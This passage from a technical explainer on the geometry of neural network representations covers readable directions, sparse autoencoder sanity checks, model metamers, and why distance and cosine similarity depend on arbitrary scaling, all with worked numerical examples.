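On the bent curve, dates one month apart are more similar than dates two months apart, as they should be, but so are dates four months apart. Distance along the curve still grows steadily with the number of months. Modell and colleagues suggest that a network might bend its curves this way because the next layer starts by taking weighted sums. The extra dimensions let a single weighted sum compute more complicated functions of the date, such as one that peaks every four months.

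The researchers tested the theory on colour names, dates, and the years of the twentieth century. For colours and dates they used an OpenAI model that turns text into 3,072 numbers, and for years they used GPT-2. They estimated distance along each curve by stepping from neighbour to neighbour. For dates, this distance had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days apart, whereas cosine similarity did not match the time between dates that were far apart. The evidence for colours was weaker.

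The years lay in almost perfect order, but recent years were more spread out. Modell and colleagues got a much better fit, with a correlation of 0.99, when they replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On that scale, the gap between 1989 and 1999 is 4.6 times the gap between 1900 and 1910. People may well find this natural, since recent decades feel more distinct. But the researchers chose the scale after the simpler one had failed, and freedom to choose a scale makes a good fit easier to find.

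If cosine similarity is reliable only at short range, that is a serious problem for outlier detection, because outliers are by definition far from the training points. A detector could still identify inputs unlike anything in the training data, but its ranking of them may have little to do with how strange people would find them. Measuring along the curve doesn't solve this, because any path from an outlier to the training data has to cross a long gap with no data points.

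The evidence for a mismatch at long range is limited to dates in one model. Modell and colleagues also had to reduce the 3,072 numbers to a few dimensions before the distances between dates or colours matched a simple scale. The dimensions they discarded often had clear structure too, which they attribute to a richer kind of similarity than the calendar or the colour wheel captures. A detector that uses all 3,072 numbers would measure some mixture of the simple scale and this richer similarity.

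### What produces the circles

Circles can also arise without any need to calculate with dates. Prieto and colleagues used a network that recorded which words appear in passages of Wikipedia. They found that January appears more often with February and December than with August. These patterns are enough to make a circle even without a network, as the researchers showed by plotting the raw word data for the twelve months along the two directions of greatest variation. A trained network with 1,000 numbers reproduced the circle.

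Whether such a network forms a circle depends on how many numbers it can use to represent the features. In a smaller test, Prieto and colleagues used 12 artificial features whose correlations followed a cycle. Networks with fewer than six numbers arranged the features in a circle, while those with six to ten placed them in opposite pairs. With 12 numbers, each feature had its own direction at right angles to the rest. The correlations were the same in every case, so a network can lack the circle even when the cycle is present in the data.

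Prieto and colleagues contrast these features, which record whether something is present, with features that store a quantity. They trained a small network on 1,000 US cities to predict which direction one city lies from another. Each pair appeared only once, so the network could not rely on some cities appearing together more often. It learned something close to a map. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the directions that represent the cities' coordinates, and to 22% when they removed only those directions.

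In the first network, a short distance therefore means that two words appear together, while in the second it means that two cities are near each other. A plot of the points doesn't show which meaning applies. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the shape matches how often things appear together in the data, though they leave the harder cases in real language models to future work.

Even when a model uses a shape, some points on it may have no meaning. Engels and colleagues had reported that words for early and late times shift a day's position on the circle towards the previous or next day, as if position varied continuously with time. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether the points between two days mean anything. They found such shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees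 apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

They then moved a day's activation vector halfway towards the next day, which had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for an event. Moving it in a direction outside the plane of the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. When they moved an early layer's activation vector around the circle in equal steps, the later layers' activations changed little near each day and rapidly between days. Activations from ordinary web text also left the gaps between the days empty. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

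If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle with a radius of 1, Monday and Tuesday are 0.87 apart, and the point on the circle halfway between them is 0.45 from each. A detector that classifies anything within the usual distance between neighbouring days as familiar would include this point, although ordinary text does not seem to produce it. The distances between the seven days have a clear meaning, but not every position between the days does.

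### Regions with flat sides

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the unit of meaning is a region of the space. In a network whose neurons replace negative totals with zero, each neuron is either on or off. Each combination of on and off neurons in the later layers corresponds to a flat-sided region, called a polytope, within which those layers apply the same linear formula to every input. Neighbouring regions usually have similar formulas.

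In the dog and wheel example, suppose the next layer has a dog neuron that turns on when 2z₁ − z₂ exceeds 1.5 and a wheel neuron that turns on when 2z₂ − z₁ does. A dog at (2, 1) gives the pattern on–off, and so does a dog that registers twice as strongly, at (4, 2). A wheel at (1, 2) gives off–on, and a blank picture gives off–off. Counting the neurons that differ puts the two dogs 0 apart, a dog and the blank picture 1 apart, and a dog and the wheel 2 apart. These counts match the number of objects someone would have to add or remove to turn one picture into the other, whereas Euclidean distance puts the first dog closer to the wheel than to the second dog.

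Evidence from real networks gives this idea some support. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, Black and colleagues counted the neurons that differed between two images and divided by the Euclidean distance between their activation vectors. This ratio was higher for images of different classes than for images of the same class, which suggests that there are more boundaries between classes. The difference was small but grew towards the output, and it was absent in an untrained network.

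Black and colleagues also multiplied all the activations in a layer by the same number. This left the direction unchanged but eventually changed the network's answer, for example from cougar to cheetah, so a direction keeps its meaning only over a certain range. They expected the answer to change where boundaries were dense, but many changes occurred far from the origin, where boundaries were sparse. They were unsure whether the approach is worth the effort, since the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

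A simpler proposal is to fit one region to each concept. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, used a cone around the concept's average direction, cut off at a minimum and maximum distance from the origin. They made each region just large enough to contain 50 examples of a concept, then tested it on 50 new ones. On average the regions contained 94% of the new examples.

But the regions for visual concepts also contained most other images. Tang and colleagues measured this with a score that equals 0.5 when a region is as likely to contain an unrelated image as a relevant one. Visual concepts averaged 0.50 to 0.55, depending on the network. Even at 0.55, a region that holds 94% of the relevant images would hold about 77% of the others. Concepts defined by particular words scored higher, at 0.79 in one language model. A single unusual example can make a region much wider, so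 tighter boundaries might exclude more unrelated images. With the current boundaries, lying within the range of known dog pictures is very weak evidence that a picture shows a dog.

### Identical to a network, unrecognisable to people

Jenelle Feather and colleagues tested short distances more severely in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). In colour vision, metamers are lights with different wavelengths that look the same to people. Feather and colleagues made metamers for networks by adjusting noise until its activations in a chosen layer matched those of a natural image or sound. They then asked people to identify the resulting images and sounds.

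People often could not recognise metamers made from late layers at all, even though the network gave them the same label as the original. This was true of networks for vision and hearing, including some trained without labels. Two inputs can therefore be almost zero distance apart in these layers without seeming alike to a person. A detector that uses only such a layer's activations also cannot flag the metamer of an ordinary dog photograph, because the metamer and the photograph produce nearly the same activations there.

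The studies that found agreement with human judgement compared photographs or moderately distorted copies of them, so metamers don't contradict their findings. Among such images, those that the network places close together may usually look alike. Feather and colleagues searched for exceptions in the much larger set of possible images. Their result limits the claim about distances to the kinds of input on which someone has tested it. That is a problem for outlier detection, which has to handle inputs that nobody anticipated.

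Supporters of distances can reply that ordinary training is to blame. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues studied classifiers trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to an image. When they adjusted one image until its activation vector matched that of another, the result looked to people like the second image, which did not happen with an ordinary classifier. Feather and colleagues also found that this kind of training made metamers easier for people to recognise, but a gap between people and networks remained. A network's resistance to misleading changes did not reliably predict how recognisable its metamers were. Metamers that people could not recognise were often unrecognisable to other networks too, so part of what makes two inputs "close" seems to be peculiar to each network.

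## Whether a direction's meaning belongs to the network or to the observer

A direction can look meaningful for different reasons. People may see a pattern in a few examples that doesn't hold in others, as with neuron 221 in BERT. The pattern may be real but already present in the input, in which case almost any network would pass it on. Or the network may have learned to represent a property and use it to produce its output. Top-activating examples can look the same in all three cases, so researchers need other tests to distinguish the cases.

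### Untrained networks have readable directions too

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so anything people can read in its activations comes from the input or from the network's layout. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights against autoencoders trained on copies of those models with randomised weights. A language model explained 100 directions from each autoencoder, then used the explanations to judge which highlighted words in other passages activated each direction.

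Trained and randomised networks had similar AUROCs across model sizes and layers. Both did much better than a control in which each word got a new random vector every time it appeared.

The control suggests that readable directions can come from the input words themselves. A language model normally converts each word or word fragment into a fixed vector. Random weights scramble that vector in the same way each time, so a direction can still respond to a particular word. In an untrained network, one direction responded to "trainers" and another to "papers". People could easily name these directions and predict what would activate them, so the directions are meaningful to people even though the network has learned nothing about trainers or papers.

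A little algebra shows why this happens. If an input is a sum of features, x = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + …, then multiplying it by any weights W gives

Wx = s₁(Wf₁) + s₂(Wf₂) + …

Each feature still has a direction, but a different one. Suppose an untrained layer receives the earlier dog and wheel vectors, (2, 1) and (1, 2), and its two neurons have arbitrary weights (1, −1) and (2, 1). The dog becomes (1, 5) and the wheel becomes (−1, 4). The direction (4, 1) now scores 9 for the dog and 0 for the wheel, so it isolates dogs as well as the old direction did.

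Replacing negative totals with zero complicates this, but doesn't necessarily destroy the structure. In small experiments, word vectors became easier to rebuild from a few directions after they passed through an untrained network. Random noise did too, which suggests that untrained layers can also create some of this structure. The researchers did not determine whether preserving structure or creating it matters more in language models.

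Trained and randomised networks had similar average scores, but their directions behaved differently. In trained networks, directions in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of words, while in randomised networks they stayed tied to one word or a few. Only the trained networks had directions that responded to many different words and still had accurate explanations. The researchers concluded that a high average score does not prove that a network has learned anything complex.

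Other tests distinguish trained networks from random ones more clearly. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a search for features in the raw coordinates of three language models. The trained models had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.84, while versions with random weights had 0.60 to 0.68. None of 175 features reached the 0.75 threshold in the random versions of Qwen and Gemma, but 11 did in the random version of Mistral. The researchers used only one set of random weights for each model.

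Retraining the autoencoder can also help show whether a direction's meaning belongs to the network. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports high explanation scores for directions in a randomised GPT-2, but those directions did not recur when the researchers trained new autoencoders. However, Barez and colleagues note that even in trained networks, often fewer than half of the directions recur.

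### Random directions in place of learned ones

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. Each item in an autoencoder's list has an input direction and an output direction, like a transcoder feature. In two versions, they fixed one set of directions at random values and trained the rest. In a third, they let training change the output directions, but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

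One of several tests on Gemma 2 2B was causal editing, in which a method has to change one fact and leave related facts alone. For example, it should make the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that Parisians speak French. The score is the average of the method's success at changing the one fact and its success at preserving the others.

| Version of the autoencoder | Share of variation reconstructed | Causal editing score |
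|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Output directions kept near random starts | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Output directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Input directions fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The two columns come from different autoencoder designs. The version whose output directions stayed near their random starting values scored 0.88 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. At one setting, classifiers that used a single item from the version with fixed random output directions matched the 0.70 accuracy achieved with the fully trained version. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing current tests does not establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. They suggest that in a list of tens of thousands of items, some will match any given concept by chance.

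The results are weaker evidence against learned directions than they seem. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other direction, so the best-performing "random" version could still learn a lot. In causal editing, a method that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail to make the intended change but would leave other facts alone. Fully trained autoencoders scored 0.22 to 0.24 above that baseline, while those with output directions fixed at random scored only 0.07 to 0.12 above it.

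The interpretability result is harder to dismiss, because about 30% of the items scored above 0.7 even with input directions fixed at random. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of the tests rather than a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

They also tested whether an autoencoder that reconstructs activations well has found the right features. They generated activation vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each reconstructed about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

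A more demanding task can distinguish learned directions from random ones. In one such task, a language model completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that an autoencoder with fixed random output directions was much worse than a trained one at controlling which name the model produced with a few items.

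Random directions are good enough for some other purposes. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) looked for traces of additional training in a model's activations. One set of random directions detected the change as well as a trained autoencoder did, so the paper concluded that the detection was not evidence about the learned features. The trained autoencoder was needed only to name what had changed, and the comparison with random directions could not confirm that those names were right.

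### Do learned directions help with practical tasks?

If an autoencoder has found the concepts a network uses, those concepts should help classify inputs, especially when labelled examples are scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a place was in Manhattan. They built classifiers from up to 128 autoencoder directions in Gemma 2 9B and compared them with five methods that worked directly on the activations: logistic regression, regression on the main axes of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. The simplest, logistic regression, finds one weighted sum of the activations that separates the two answers.

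The team tested whether adding the autoencoder to the options helps someone who tries every method and keeps whichever does best on a separate set of validation examples. With plenty of data, the autoencoder was the best option on the validation examples for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including it slightly lowered the average final result. It gave no meaningful improvement when examples were scarce or one answer was much more common. Logistic regression also did better on average when some labels were wrong or the test inputs differed from the training inputs.

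An earlier report had found a small advantage for autoencoders, and Kantamneni and colleagues showed how a weak comparison could produce such a result. In a smaller set of tasks, autoencoders beat the other methods 2.2% of the time when all the methods used only the last word's activations. That share rose to 19.6% when the autoencoders used every word in the passage, then fell to 8.7% when the other methods could also use every word.

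These results count against the claim that autoencoders give people better concepts for classifying text, but they do not show that the learned directions are meaningless. Logistic regression starts with labels that people supply and can use every neuron to match them. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a list of the network's true features might offer only a slight advantage over logistic regression.

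A successful classifier does not show that the network uses the property being classified. One direction separated human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The label "written by AI" seemed to fit because ChatGPT's passages in that dataset more often ended with a full stop.

A second dataset can expose such mistakes. Another direction detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. The direction never activated on the French phrase, so it was responding to the English expression rather than to the idea of a living room.

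The same study provides some of the better evidence that a direction's meaning can be independent of the labels people use to find it. A direction that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text did not match a standard dataset's labels for some sentences. When three language models judged the sentences again, their judgments differed from many of the dataset's labels. On the sentences where most of the models' judgments differed from the dataset's labels, the single direction was considerably more accurate than logistic regression trained on the original labels, though human judges would have made the result stronger.

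### Readable structure that the network ignores

A direction can have a clear and stable meaning without affecting the output. Suppose a network receives a number x and has to give its size without the sign. Two neurons are enough:

a₁ = max(0, x)  and  a₂ = max(0, −x)

A small network can compute the absolute value of a number x with two hidden units. The first outputs x when x is positive, the second outputs −x when x is negative, and each outputs 0 otherwise. The next layer adds the two values. An input of 3 gives (3, 0), an input of −3 gives (0, 3), and the output is 3 both times. The score along the direction (1, −1) is the first value minus the second, which equals x. Anyone could label this direction correctly and predict its score for every new input, but the next layer uses only the sum. If a researcher changes (3, 0) to (2, 1), the score along (1, −1) falls from 3 to 1 and the output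 remains 3.

This is a problem for any method that studies one layer's activations without looking at later layers. Activations carry many patterns from the data, and the network may use only some of them. The unused patterns also affect distances. The inputs 3 and −3 are 4.24 apart in the two-neuron layer, although the network treats them identically.

Such a method can also split useful information into the wrong features. Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder will tend to learn one feature for each of the four combinations, just as it tends to merge "apostrophe" and "negative verb". Nothing in that layer's activations shows that the network uses colour and shape separately.

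One reply is that researchers can include information about later layers. Transcoders do this to some extent, and researchers can also train autoencoders to preserve the model's final answers. Critics respond that this concedes their point that the activations of one layer are not enough. They add that these methods can still reproduce patterns that later layers don't use. If a layer only rotates its input, for example, a transcoder will carry over any pattern in the data.

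Another reply is that people don't always need to divide information the way the network does. It is useful to know that a network represents red squares, even if it handles "red" and "square" separately. Critics object that this standard is too easy to meet, because the original neurons contain the same information, divided differently. But many neurons are hard to interpret, so a list of recognisable combinations would be an improvement for someone who only wants to know what information is present, though it would be less useful for explaining why the network gave a particular answer.

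The examples show what can go wrong, but not how often it does in trained networks. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens.

### Reading a concept and changing it

In an intervention test, researchers add a multiple of a direction to an activation vector, run the remaining layers and compare the output with the original. If the direction means "past tense", adding it should make the model write in the past tense. Adding the unused direction in the two-neuron network doesn't change the output, so the test shows that the network doesn't use it.

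A change in the output is weak evidence by itself. Random directions can also change the tone of a model's text, so researchers need to compare the effect with those of random directions of the same length. An intervention can also create activations that no input would produce. In the two-neuron network, one neuron is always at zero, so no input produces (2, 1). Adding a "red square" direction might change answers about both colour and shape even if the network represents them separately. A lack of effect is also inconclusive, because other neurons may compensate.

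The best direction for reading a concept is often the wrong one for changing it. In the dog and wheel example, a researcher can use the direction (2, −1) to read dogs without interference from wheels, but has to add (2, 1) to add a dog.

| Vector added | Change in dogs | Change in wheels |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), the vector for one dog | +1 | 0 |
| (1.2, −0.6), along the reading direction | +1 | −0.8 |

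Both vectors raise the dog reading by the same amount, but the one along the reading direction also removes most of a wheel. Using (2, 1) to read dogs is the opposite mistake. A dog then scores 5 and a wheel, at (1, 2), scores 4, so a wheel looks like four-fifths of a dog. The reading direction and the dog's own direction would be the same if dog and wheel were at right angles, but superposition makes it impossible for all features to be at right angles at once.

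Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, call this kind of gap a "predict/control discrepancy". They suggest it may also arise because a network has several vectors for the same concept, each with a different effect on its output. A researcher could find a vector that predicts the concept well but has little effect when changed.

Redefining angles can sometimes remove the gap. Lee and colleagues describe a proof by Park and colleagues that, with a suitable rule for measuring angles, one direction in a model's last layer can be used both to read a concept and to change it. The earlier Mahalanobis rescaling removes the gap for dogs and wheels because it puts their directions at right angles. But Lee and colleagues cite later work showing that such rescaling can make even random vectors nearly perpendicular, so right angles that appear after rescaling are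 poor evidence that two concepts are separate in the network.

An autoencoder's directions can also mix concepts, so that changing one property changes others too. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing pairs of texts. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in tone, colour and texture but not in shape or object. The method explains the difference between the two texts' activation vectors with as few changes as possible, without needing anyone to label what changed.

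Joshi and colleagues prove that this method recovers a separate direction for changing each concept under certain conditions. The network must represent concepts along directions, the concepts that vary cannot outnumber the dimensions, and each concept must stay fixed in some pairs while the others change. If everything pretty in the data were also pink, the method could not separate the two. The proof does not show that a real language model meets these conditions, but the method often outperformed ordinary sparse autoencoders in their experiments.

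### A result that would settle the question

The strongest evidence that a direction's meaning belongs to the network would be a direction that passes the random-network control and the tests on a second dataset and by intervention, all under the same label. Researchers who think they have found a direction for living rooms, for example, would write down before testing which passages should activate it and how it should affect the model's answers.

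The control would be to run the same search on several networks with random weights. The test passages would need to include descriptions of sofas and fireplaces that never use the phrase "living room", because even an untrained network can respond to a fixed phrase. The direction in the trained network should identify these passages much more accurately than any direction found in the random networks.

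The researchers would then test the same label and direction on other material, such as French novels and property listings. Finally, they would find the matching direction for changing the concept and adjust the activations along it, within their normal range. The model should become more or less likely to place a scene in a living room, while its answers about who is present and what language they speak should stay the same. Random changes of the same size should not have this effect.

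Each test rules out a mistake that the others could miss. The "trainers" direction would fail the control, because untrained networks have such a direction too. The English "living room" direction would fail on French text, and the direction that records a number's sign would fail the intervention.

One direction passing all the tests would show that its meaning belongs to the network. To find out how common such directions are, researchers would have to draw directions at random from an autoencoder's list and report how many pass. Choosing the most promising ones instead would not answer the sceptic's main objection.

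## Whether any one way of measuring distance is the right one

Step 3 of the sceptical argument is that distances have no human meaning because they depend on unreadable neurons and directions. One way to test this is to change a layer's activations without changing what the network does. If a change makes the neurons unreadable but leaves the distances alone, unreadable neurons are not a good reason to doubt distances. A change that alters the distances but not the network's behaviour would be a different reason to doubt them.

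### Rotation changes the neurons but not the distances

Rotating the axes multiplies every activation vector by a matrix R for which RᵀR is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector as it was. The squared distance between two rotated points is therefore

‖Ra − Rb‖² = (a − b)ᵀ RᵀR (a − b) = ‖a − b‖²

The same cancellation preserves every cosine similarity, and it is why the distances in AlexNet stayed the same when Bau's team rotated its axes.

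In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) describe GloVe word vectors, which have 300 numbers each, using two sets of axes, one a rotation of the other. Many of the axes from independent component analysis have themes that people can recognise, such as France or guns, while the axes from principal component analysis have none.

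The cosine similarity between "ultraviolet" and "light" is 0.485 on both sets of axes. On the readable axes, one for the spectrum contributes 0.296 and one for chemistry contributes 0.030, so a person can see what the two words share. On the unreadable axes, the same total comes from many small contributions that nobody can name. Yamagiwa and colleagues named the readable axes from the top few words on each, which is the kind of evidence that misled people about BERT, but the two totals are equal whether or not the names are right.

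Step 3 therefore doesn't follow. Entangled neurons make a distance hard to explain, but they can't make it meaningless, because another set of axes may give exactly the same distance in terms people can understand. The sceptic needs a different argument, though the distance may still be meaningless for other reasons.

### Rescaling changes the distances but not the neurons

A better argument starts from the step that replaces negative totals with zero, which engineers call a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. For any positive number a,

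max(0, a × t) = a × max(0, t)

If someone multiplies a neuron's incoming weights and constant by *a*, its activation becomes *a* times as large for every input. If they also divide its outgoing weights by *a*, the next layer receives the same totals as before, so the network gives the same output for every input.

Suppose a detector measures how far inputs lie from a centre at (0, 0), with input P at (3, 0) and input Q at (0, 2). A neuron in the next layer weights the first activation by 2 and the second by 1. Suppose we now scale the first neuron's activation by 1/3 and triple its outgoing weight.

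| | Original network | First neuron scaled by 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Position of P | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Position of Q | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Distance of P from the centre | 3 | 1 |
| Distance of Q from the centre | 2 | 2 |
| Next neuron's total for P | 2 × 3 = 6 | 6 × 1 = 6 |
| Next neuron's total for Q | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 |

P is the more unusual input in the original network and Q is in the rescaled copy, although both networks give the same output for every input. A detector that flags distances above 2.5 would flag P in the original and neither input in the copy.

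Cosine similarity has the same problem. In the dog and wheel example, a picture with both objects is at (3, 3) and has a similarity of 0.95 with both the dog at (2, 1) and the wheel at (1, 2). Tripling the first neuron raises the picture's similarity to 0.99 with the dog but only 0.96 with the wheel. Dividing the first neuron by 3 instead swaps these two values. So whether the picture is more similar to the dog or the wheel depends on a scaling factor that has no effect on the network's output.

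Rescaling the neurons changes the distances between inputs but leaves each neuron as readable as before, because the inputs that activate it most are the same, in the same order. So even if people could read every neuron in a layer perfectly, that would not determine which inputs are far apart. Rotation can make the neurons unreadable without changing the distances.

Measurements that people choose have this problem too. If a botanist records petal length in millimetres instead of centimetres, differences in length count ten times as much in every distance. The botanist can correct this because the axes have units, but a neuron's activation has no units, and nobody decided that a difference of 1 on one neuron should count as much as a difference of 1 on another.

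### A distance that survives both changes

Mahalanobis distance avoids the problem because it divides each difference by the spread of the training data in that direction. Suppose the first neuron has a standard deviation of 3 across the training data, the second has a standard deviation of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Then P's distance from (0, 0) is 3/3 = 1 and Q's is 2/1 = 2. If the first neuron's activations shrink to a third, their standard deviation does too, so P's distance is still 1/1 = 1 and Q's is still 2.

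The proof covers any invertible linear change, which includes rotating, stretching and skewing the axes. Let z′ = Az + t, where A is an invertible matrix and t is a fixed shift. The recomputed mean and covariance are

μ′ = Aμ + t  and  Σ′ = AΣAᵀ

The shift cancels when we subtract the mean, so

D(z′)² = (z − μ)ᵀ Aᵀ (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹ A (z − μ)

= (z − μ)ᵀ Aᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹ Σ⁻¹ A⁻¹A (z − μ)

= (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) = D(z)²

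The same proof works for the rescaled distance between two points. It requires an invertible covariance matrix, which doesn't exist if a neuron never activates or if two neurons always have the same activation. A common fix is to add a small constant to each neuron's variance, but this brings back some dependence on scale, because the same constant has a larger effect on neurons with small activations.

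Mahalanobis distance also assumes that rarer variation should count for more. It gives a large weight to any direction along which the training data hardly vary, whatever that direction represents. Suppose a layer represents a dog's build with a standard deviation of 2 and the brightness of the picture's border with a standard deviation of 0.1. A dog whose build differs from the average by 4 is at a distance of 2, while an average dog in a picture whose border brightness differs from the average by 0.5 is at a distance of 5. Most people would find the dog's build stranger than the border, whose novelty is an example of what Dietterich calls nuisance novelty.

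Mahalanobis distance removes the effect of the neurons' arbitrary scales by weighting differences according to how much the sample varies, so the weights depend on which training data someone collected. If the data had included more varied borders, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same picture would be at a distance of 1.

A distance that stays the same under stretching and skewing has another drawback. On a sheet of paper, these changes can turn any triangle into any other, so the distance must give the same measurements for every triangle. If a dog, a wolf and a wheel are the only three training points in a two-neuron layer, Mahalanobis rescaling puts every pair 2.45 apart, whatever triangle they form. A layer of 384 neurons needs more than 385 training points before the rescaled distances carry any information about which points are close.

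### Cosine similarities that depend on an arbitrary choice

Cosine similarity is popular because many people assume that a vector's direction carries the meaning and its length matters less. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied a kind of model that recommends items, such as films, to users, and showed that training can leave the cosine similarities undetermined.

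The data form a table X with a row for each user and a column for each film. The model learns two smaller tables, A and B, so that

X ≈ XABᵀ

Each row of XA is a vector for a user, each row of B is a vector for a film, and the model predicts a user's interest in a film from the dot product of their vectors. One common training rule minimises

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + α‖ABᵀ‖²

The term on the right discourages large values, which helps the model generalise. Both terms contain A and B only as the product ABᵀ. If D is any diagonal matrix without zeros on its diagonal, then (AD)(D⁻¹Bᵀ) = ABᵀ, so replacing A with AD and B with BD⁻¹ gives an equally good solution. This multiplies each coordinate of the user vectors by some number and divides the same coordinate of the film vectors by that number.

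A small example shows how much this matters.

| Version | Film 1 | Film 2 | User | Predicted scores | Cosine similarity of the films |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (3, 3) | 6 and 0 | 0 |
| Films' first coordinate tripled | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (1, 3) | 6 and 0 | 0.8 |
| Films' second coordinate tripled | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | (3, 1) | 6 and 0 | −0.8 |

The films come out as unrelated, similar or nearly opposite depending on the choice of D, which doesn't affect any prediction. Steck and colleagues found that when the vectors have as many coordinates as there are films, one permitted choice of D gives every pair of different films a similarity of exactly 0.

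They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, so they knew which items belonged together. Three reasonable choices of D produced very different similarity maps from the same data.

Another common training rule replaces the penalty on the product with separate penalties on the two sets of vectors:

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + α(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Rescaling now changes the penalty, so the embeddings can only be rotated freely. Rotation doesn't change cosine similarities, so the similarities are unique. Steck and colleagues point out that they may still not be the best ones for capturing meaning.

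The derivation covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues didn't test deep networks, where developers often combine several kinds of penalty, but they expect similar or larger problems there. The rescaling argument for ReLU neurons does apply to deep networks, but it shows only that other scales would work equally well. Training might still tend to produce one scale over the others.

### Choosing angles by what words mean

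The last step of a language model resembles the film recommender, with texts in place of users and words in place of films. The model turns the text so far into a vector h and has a vector g for each possible next word. The probability of a word is proportional to exp(h · g). Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that the probabilities stay the same if

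g becomes Ag + t  and  h becomes (Aᵀ)⁻¹h

for any invertible matrix A and shift t. The matrices cancel in the dot product, and the shift adds the same amount to every word's score, which has no effect once the probabilities are made to add up to 1. The training error depends only on these probabilities, so it can't favour one set of angles over another. The recommender with a penalty on the product ABᵀ has the same freedom, and rescaling single coordinates is a special case of it.

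Park and colleagues therefore used a principle about meaning to choose how to compute angles. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination of the two. A change from English to French and a change from English to Russian are not separable, because a word can't undergo both at once. A causal inner product is a rule for computing angles that puts every pair of separable concepts at right angles.

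Checking every pair of concepts would be impractical, so they added an assumption about words drawn at random from the vocabulary: learning that such a word is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to a rule that uses the covariance matrix Σ of the word vectors:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) gives an equivalent method: multiply each word vector by Σ^(−1/2), then take the ordinary dot product. This is the Mahalanobis rescaling, with the covariance Σ computed over the vocabulary instead of the training inputs. The assumption about separable concepts gives a reason to use these weights that rarity alone does not. But the rule still depends on a sample, in which each word counts once no matter how rarely people use it.

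Critics replied that the rescaling produces right angles almost everywhere. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) applied it to emotion words in Gemma 2B. Joy and sadness came out roughly at right angles, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories filled with unrelated objects gave the same pattern, and so did random, untrained word vectors.

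This is partly because vectors in large spaces are nearly perpendicular by default. Gemma 2B uses 2,048 numbers per vector, and two random vectors of that size typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero. The rescaling then pushes the word vectors further apart, as it did with the three training points. Right angles therefore neither confirm nor refute that the rule matches human concepts. Defending the rule requires a test that random vectors would fail.

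Ordinary angles may reflect meaning better than the algebra suggests. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) used standard cosine similarity to compare 27 concepts in LLaMA-2. When word pairs differed in the same concept, their difference vectors were noticeably aligned, while difference vectors for separate concepts were almost perpendicular. Random vectors would also be almost perpendicular, so that result is weak evidence, but they would not be aligned.

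Jiang and colleagues attribute the alignment to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps. To make an impossible word very unlikely, the model must score it far below the alternatives. Each step that raises the dot product h · g adds a little of h to g and a little of g to h, so the two end up pointing the same way. Many other arrangements would give the same probabilities, but gradient descent tends to reach this one.

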